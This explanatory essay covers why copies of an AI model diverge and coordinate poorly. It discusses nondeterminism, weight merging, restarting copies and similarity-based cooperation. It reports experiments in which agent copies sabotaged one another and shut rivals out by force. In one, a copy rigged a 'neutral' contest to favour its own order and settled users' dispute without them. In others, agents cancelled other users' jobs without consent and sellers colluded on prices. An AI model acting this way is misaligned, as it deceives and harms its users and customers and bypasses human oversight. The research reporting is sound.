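Jones' equation treats all N researchers as interchangeable, but copies of a model are fully interchangeable only when they start. Copies with the same weights can behave differently because of chance, what each has read, and what each has been told to do.

### Chance and rounding

The mildest source of difference is the random choice of tokens, which can also help copies divide up tasks. In practice, copies still differ even when the temperature is set to zero, which should remove this randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 report by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, and the most common version appeared 78 times. Two answers picked at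 random would match less than 8% of the time.

All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from the left gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 back down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order in which the chips add numbers depends on how many requests they are processing together, which depends on how busy the server is. A tiny difference in the result changes which token the model picks only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but once one token differs, the model generates the rest from a different text. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order never changes, and all 1,000 answers were then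 identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new method took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Variation of this kind rarely gives a team new ideas. Queens is part of New York City, so both answers about Feynman are right. The agents that built a computer game probably all worded their reasoning differently, but most still chose the same branch name. The variation does make mistakes harder to investigate, because restarting a copy from the same context may not reproduce what it did.

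### What a copy has read, been told and stored

Copies diverge much further when they do different work. Two agents that start with the same 20,000 tokens of instructions and then each read 180,000 tokens of different files share only a tenth of their contexts. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, agents that began with the same prompt specialised and even built their own tools.

Assigned roles make copies differ from the start. Anthropic also built two small organisations, a consultancy and a software team, whose agents had different roles and a common goal. The organisations found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent. An agent with a narrow role may leave ethical objections to others, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of roles, because the organisations also had more agents, which exchanged messages. Yang and colleagues found that giving identical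 agents different roles raised accuracy very little on questions with a right answer.

Many developers let agents keep notes in files between sessions, and these notes can make one copy more useful than another. Suppose an agent with notes on a company's billing system can repair a fault there in 10 minutes, while a new copy needs 40. Both need 30 minutes for a fault anywhere else. The team saves time by sending billing faults to the first agent, even though both run the same model. *Bits and Bobs 12/15/25* (2025), a commentator's notes on technology, reports that somebody had trouble getting agents to trade, and suggests that agents with the same abilities have little to trade until one of them stores something useful. An agent can easily lose this advantage, though, because anybody can copy its notes.

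Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, changes a copy's weights. Copies with different fine-tuning no longer have the same skills, and a test of one is weaker evidence about the others.

The largest differences arise when a team mixes model versions, because different versions may interpret the same note differently. A team can end up with mixed versions when a developer updates the model during a long project. OpenAI mixed versions deliberately in its work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

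### Why separately trained copies do not merge cleanly

It would be convenient to train a thousand copies on a thousand tasks and then combine them into one model that could do everything. The simplest method is to average their weights. Let θ₀ be the original weights and τᵢ the change that training on task i made to them. The merged weights are

θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)/n

Suppose eight copies are each trained on a different task. Task 1 requires a particular weight to rise by 0.8, and the other seven require no change to it. Averaging the copies raises the weight by only 0.1. If task 2 instead requires the weight to fall by 0.8, the two changes cancel out. Other methods scale the changes up or drop some of the conflicting ones, but they don't solve the problem.

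*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods of merging eight copies at a time. One method often did much worse than the rest. Models merged with the other four typically lost 10 to 25% of the separate copies' performance.

The choice of tasks affected the results much more than the method did. When the researchers averaged eight copies of the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, its accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive fell only from 97.1% to 95.1%. Its accuracy at judging whether two questions meant the same thing fell from 88.7% to 62.4%, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers then merged 25 groups of eight models chosen at random from a public collection. Only one group stayed within 10% of its original performance, and about two-thirds lost more than 30% on their worst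 task.

Conflicts between the weight changes hardly predicted these losses. A better predictor was how differently the copies represented the same input in their internal states. Cao and colleagues give a formula for this. If Δ is the greatest distance between the copies' internal states and d is the number of dimensions, they state that no weighted average can have a squared error below

Δ² × d / (2(d + 1))

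The formula fits the least favourable case, in which d + 1 copies are all equally far apart, and is not a minimum for every set of copies. With two copies, the midpoint is Δ/2 from each, so the squared error is Δ²/4 however many dimensions there are. With eight copies that are all equally far apart, the squared error is at least 0.44Δ². Merging therefore gets harder as the number of very different specialists grows, but the formula doesn't give the number of wrong answers a given error will cause.

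Longer separate training also makes merging harder. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), language models scored 78.2% on their own tasks after 256 training steps and 81.9% after 2,048. But with every merging method, the merged model was at least 2.4% less accurate when it was made from the 2,048-step models.

Some merges succeed. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), skills survive best when the models are similar in size and their tasks are related. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a merged model can outperform both the original model and every fine-tuned version that went into it. However, fewer than half of those versions beat the original on the tests used, so most had little added skill to lose. With Qwen-8B, a merge of four versions performed better than the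 original model, but a merge of twelve performed worse.

Adjusting the specialists before merging them can also help. The method in *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) keeps each specialist's answers on its own task but makes it respond to the other tasks as the original model would. This improved the merged models in all the main experiments. The method needs examples of the other tasks in advance, which a team that discovers its tasks as it works may not have.

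Central training is a better way than merging to keep copies behaving like one mind. Copies send what they have learned, as text, to one training run, which regularly sends updated weights back to all of them. Ordinary training already averages changes calculated on thousands of chips. This works because each change is tiny and all the chips then continue from the same weights, so they never drift far apart. The resulting model has learned from every copy's experience, though it may be less skilled at each task than a specialist.

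### Specialists and interchangeable copies

Suppose a team of 100 copies has 1,000 tasks of two types, A and B. A generalist needs 10 minutes per task of either type. A specialist needs 8 minutes per task of its own type and 30 per task of the other type, which it helps with when tasks of its own type run out. The table gives the team's finishing time in minutes.

| Tasks of type A and type B | 100 generalists | 50 specialists of each type | Specialists in proportion to the tasks |
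|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 800 and 200 | 100 | 108 | 80 |
| 1,000 and none | 100 | 126 | 80 |

A firm with human specialists gets the results in the middle column for months, because it cannot retrain or replace them quickly. A company with AI copies can stop 30 specialists of one type and start 30 of the other, so fine-tuned copies lose much less when demand changes. The company still needs memory for each set of weights, and its chips are most efficient when they process many copies with the same weights together. Copies that specialize through their contexts are easy to fork, but each fork also takes up memory.

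The economist Robin Hanson expected a similar trade-off for copies of human minds. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks into one mind with all their adaptations. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the copy best suited to it. The experiments on merging fit his expectation fairly well.

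### Restarting from a common state

A team can end copies that have drifted apart and start new ones from a saved state, instead of merging them. The best-known early account of this practice is Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy run by emulations, computer models of particular human brains. In that economy, "spurs" do most of the work. These are copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire when it closes. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but lose the chance to learn from their tasks. He said in an interview that most emulations would be spurs lasting only a few hours (MIT IDE, *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, 2016).

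The researcher Carl Shulman had proposed something similar six years earlier in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). A company could save the state of an emulation that was rested and working at its best, start a copy from that state for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. If a task needed background knowledge, one copy could acquire it first, and the company could save that copy's state and make more copies from it.

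Old details and failed attempts clutter an AI copy's context, so the agents that wrote the C compiler began each session with an empty context. But a restart also removes anything nobody wrote down, and the new copy has to spend time reading to catch up.

Suppose a new copy needs s minutes of reading, and clutter wastes a growing share of its time, increasing by c for each minute since it started. If the team restarts its copies every T minutes, it loses a share of its time equal to about

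s/T + cT/2

This is smallest when T = √(2s/c). If the reading takes three minutes and waste grows by 0.1 percentage points a minute, copies should restart every 77 minutes, and the team loses about 8% of its time. If the reading takes 12 minutes instead, the best interval doubles to 155 minutes. Good notes that are quick to read therefore let a team restart its copies more often.

### Copies as a single organism

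Restarting can also keep copies' values alike. Shulman argued that the owner of a saved emulation could test its loyalties thoroughly, start any number of copies with those same loyalties, and end each one before experience changed its values. Such copies could form what he called a superorganism, a group whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, and could cooperate without contracts or courts.

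Shulman thought that even a mind that cared only about its own future copies would want those copies to care equally about each other. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A gets more of what it wants when B and C care about each other in the same way. He applied the argument to intelligent software in general in a January 2010 talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

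Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that minds with exactly the same values can still coordinate poorly. The identical agents that overwrote one another's files while working towards one goal are an example. He also doubted that a mind's values stay fixed while the rest of it adapts to local conditions, and thought that finding and removing changes in values might be expensive. In his view, emulations could get most of the benefits of coordination more cheaply from property rights, contracts and trade.

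AI copies with conflicting instructions lack shared aims from the start. In an August 2026 experiment by Anthropic, three such copies sabotaged one another while rewriting the same program in different languages. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials with each model.

With Mythos 5, 98% of the trials ended in a truce, meaning that all three copies agreed on how to settle the conflict. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials either ended by force, meaning that one copy shut the others out, or had no settlement. In some trials, all but one copy gave up. Copies that reached a truce had usually recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. Many apologised in writing, undid the damage and asked a person to step in.

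The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some trials one copy won by force and only later reversed what it had done. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action faster, so greater ability does not by itself make copies cooperative.

At most one of the Mythos 5 copies' three orders could succeed, and in several trials the copies agreed to a contest to see whose version of the program ran best. The copy that had to use the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losers dropped their own orders. The copies had settled a disagreement between their users without asking the users, who may find an efficient settlement like this harder to notice than a fight.

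The experiment counts against the idea that having the same weights is enough to make copies act as one. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 copies had the same training in how to treat others, but they still fought. The experiment does not refute Shulman's argument, which requires shared aims.

### One agent for each user

Users' requests usually conflict less sharply, and a compromise is possible. Paliskara and colleagues studied such cases in four settings. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget that was too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers wanted their changes merged before a release, but there was time to test only some of them. In the third, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, which had to move routine appointments to fit them in. The fourth involved group food orders, restaurant reservations and trips.

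In each setting, the researchers compared a single agent serving all users with a team of agents, one per user. The agents in a team all ran the same model and could message each other. The table shows results for the first three settings. Scores for the budget and the release are shares of the best possible result. The clinic score is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

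| What the users shared | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, each group included one user with a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent fulfilled it about twice as often as a team did.

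Open conflict explains only part of the loss, because many agents in the token-budget teams never did anything. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT and Qwen agents did work against their colleagues, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because some agent was setting priorities. Claude judged whether the other agents had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

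In the group orders, the main problem was timing. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but had it in its context only 47 to 67% of the time. When it did not, it was much less likely to fulfil the request. At the clinic, messaging could even do harm. Opus 5 teams booked more patients successfully when they could not message one another but still had the calendar and shared patient notes (81% against 70% in comparable runs).

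Better instructions removed much of the gap. A lead told to rank jobs by value helped the token-budget teams beat the single agent with four or eight users, but not with sixteen. At the clinic, three added instructions raised the success rate from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 teams and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5 teams. The instructions told each agent to insist on a same-day appointment for an urgent patient, to act on information from other callers, and to finish booking before ending a call. The teams then did better than the single agents, which did not have these instructions and might also have improved with them. The size of the improvement suggests much of the original loss came from unclear priorities and poor follow-through, which can also affect copies that serve one user.

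### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Copies with separate goals may also do badly because they all reason the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two players each choose once without knowing the other's choice, and each wants the highest score for itself. The table shows one copy's score.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| This copy cooperates | 3 | 0 |
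| This copy defects | 5 | 1 |

A copy scores more by defecting, whatever the other copy does. If both copies follow this reasoning, each gets 1, although each could have had 3. Economists would not call this a team problem, because the copies have different goals.

Some philosophers think identical players should reason differently. If two copies always make the same choice, the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each, so a copy that cooperates can expect to do better. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Evidential decision theory supports cooperating, because a copy's own choice is evidence of what the other will choose. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because neither choice causes the other.

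If the copies are only similar, whether to cooperate depends on how similar they are. Suppose the other copy makes the same choice with probability b and the opposite choice otherwise. Cooperating then scores 3b on average and defecting scores b + 5(1 − b), so by evidential reasoning cooperating is better when b is above 71%. If the other copy instead defects whenever it does not match, cooperating still scores 3b on average but defecting always scores 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 33%.

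Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how nine models respond to such information. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the old GPT-4o almost always defected. The researchers then gave the models a similarity score between 0 and 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at a score of 80%, but went back to always defecting at the highest scores. Each figure is based on only ten answers.

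The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly because they thought it would raise their own score. But some accepted the evidence of similarity too easily. Three cooperated even when the prompt said the similarity score was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that represented only random noise. Another player could exploit such a model by claiming to be similar and then defecting.

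Cooperation based on similarity is also fragile in large groups. Kundu and colleagues prove a guarantee for players who reason in the evidential way. In a stable outcome, each player falls short of the best choice that all could make together by at most

R(1 − b^(n−1))

where R is the difference between the player's highest and lowest possible scores, n is the number of players and b is the chance that another player would follow a change of strategy. For exact copies, b is 1 and the shortfall is zero. With b at 99%, the limit is 1% of R for two players, 63% for a hundred and almost all of R for a thousand. In a large team, even slight differences between copies can therefore leave the guarantee nearly worthless, though the actual result may be much better than the limit. The tested models also cooperated less in a game with more than two players.

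In practice, similar copies may match each other's choices without cooperating. Anthropic had agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and let them communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their scores. With the scores in the table, two copies that defected for 100 rounds would earn 100 each, instead of the 300 each they would earn by cooperating.

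In another of Anthropic's games, matching choices did raise the agents' earnings, at their customers' expense. Three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, and each was told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched prices to the penny without direct messages, by reading a public list.

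If all the copies serve one user, the developer can remove the dilemma by telling each copy to maximise the total score. In the example, the total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so each copy should cooperate whatever the other does. If the copies serve different users, the same instruction would sometimes require a copy to accept a worse result for its own user.
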